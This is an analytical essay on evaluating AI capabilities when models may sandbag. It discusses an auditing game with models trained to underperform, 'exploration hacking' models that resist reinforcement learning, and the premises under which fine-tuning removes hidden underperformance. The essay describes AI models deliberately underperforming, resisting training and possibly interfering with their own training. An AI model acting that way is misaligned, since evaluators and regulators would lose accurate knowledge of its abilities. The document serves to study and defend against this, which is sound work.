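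However, low scores from prompting could keep the evaluator from ever trying fine-tuning. The $5,000 training run in the Pandora's Box example had a reservation value of 55 at $1,000 a point, based on a 20% chance of success. If prompting has reached 40, the training run should come next. But many poor results from prompting look like evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the evaluator lowers the chance of success to 10%, the reservation value falls to 30, which is below 40, so the search ends with fine-tuning untested. More prompting would strengthen the mistaken belief. The evaluator can prevent this by guaranteeing fine-tuning a minimum share that results from other families can't reduce.

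### Evidence from an auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well people can detect such models. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to find those two without doing any training. It classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three normal models as suspicious. Prompting was especially misleading because one of the underperforming models gained less from it than some normal models did, so a bandit algorithm would have had little reason to continue.

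The team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test exposed the underperforming model that the team had missed. After the game, the team learned that this training would also have raised the other underperforming model's score on InterCode CTF by about 35 points. It had run out of time to build training for tasks that involve tools.

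Normal models sometimes gained from the training too, by as much as 10 points on some reasoning and science questions, and the team still classified only two of five correctly. That matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, not why its earlier score was low. But the new score has to reflect ability. In noughts and crosses, many models reached nearly 100% after training because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the demonstrated moves.

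The type of training also matters. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover abilities in models trained to resist it, while supervised fine-tuning on examples recovered them quickly. Researchers created the underperformance deliberately in both studies, and Taylor and colleagues caution that such underperformance may be easier to remove than the kind a model develops by itself.

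### When fine-tuning would remove the underperformance

The first of three premises in Redwood Research's argument for fine-tuning is that a model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks. Otherwise, training has nothing to correct. Splitting the tasks at random makes this likely when there are many. But if ten tasks are split into two groups of five and the model holds back on only one, there is an even chance that the task is in the test group. Consistent with this worry, Taylor and colleagues found that training on tasks where a model wasn't underperforming did not reliably restore its ability elsewhere. Evaluators also have a reason to keep the two sets different, since training on near-copies of the test tasks could teach the skill instead of revealing it.

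The training must also penalise underperformance. Demonstrations do this only if they are at least as good as the model's own best work, and human marking only if the markers can recognise good work. Either condition may fail when a model is better than people at the task, or succeeds in a different way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so imitating the experts might make an agent worse. One way to compensate is to give people more time, such as a week to prepare or judge something an agent does in five minutes. Reinforcement learning can also find better strategies without demonstrations, but it can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check whether the model follows them.

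Finally, training that penalises underperformance has to remove it. Redwood Research finds this plausible because "don't hold back" is a simple change, much like "don't refuse", which takes few examples to teach. But a handful of demonstrations may not be enough. If a model underperforms on only a few of many training tasks, the penalty is small and training may not remove the underperformance, which matters when a single success would be dangerous. Training may also fail to elicit some abilities. For example, a model might have a way of learning over a month of work that its developers never trained directly and can't easily train for. More speculatively, an advanced model could interfere with its own training.

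An evaluator can test part of this argument by running the whole search on a model with a known hidden ability. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest using a password-locked model for this. If a bandit algorithm allocates the effort, the test should include its allocation rule, to see whether the search reaches fine-tuning at all. Success would show that the procedure can recover a deliberately hidden ability of known size, but not whether it would find an ability that nobody has measured.

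The other option is to argue that the model isn't holding back. Redwood Research mentions smooth trends from earlier models and an unsurprising pattern of strengths and weaknesses as evidence. But many abilities don't follow smooth trends, and for some tasks nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood also judged that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, but that applied to the models of the time, so an evaluator would have to make the case again for each new model.

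### What an evaluator can still claim

An evaluator who has missed some existing techniques can still make a narrower claim about a model's capability. The evaluator can report the best score from a described pool of techniques on a given date, and add that an outside team with its own tools could raise it by only a few points. Developers and regulators can use such a claim if they can revisit the decisions they base on it.

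Future techniques limit how long a claim about a model's capabilities holds, so evaluators can't support a lasting claim about an open-weight model unless they can defend a forecast of how much elicitation will improve.

Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem than an unlisted technique. A low score from prompting and scaffolding alone can't show that a model lacks an ability unless separate evidence shows that it isn't holding back. Extra tests would reduce random error but leave the score just as misleading. If fine-tuning is added, the claim that the ability is absent depends on Redwood Research's three premises. These are most believable when there are many similar tasks and people can supply good demonstrations, and least believable for rare, long tasks at which the model may already be better than its evaluators.
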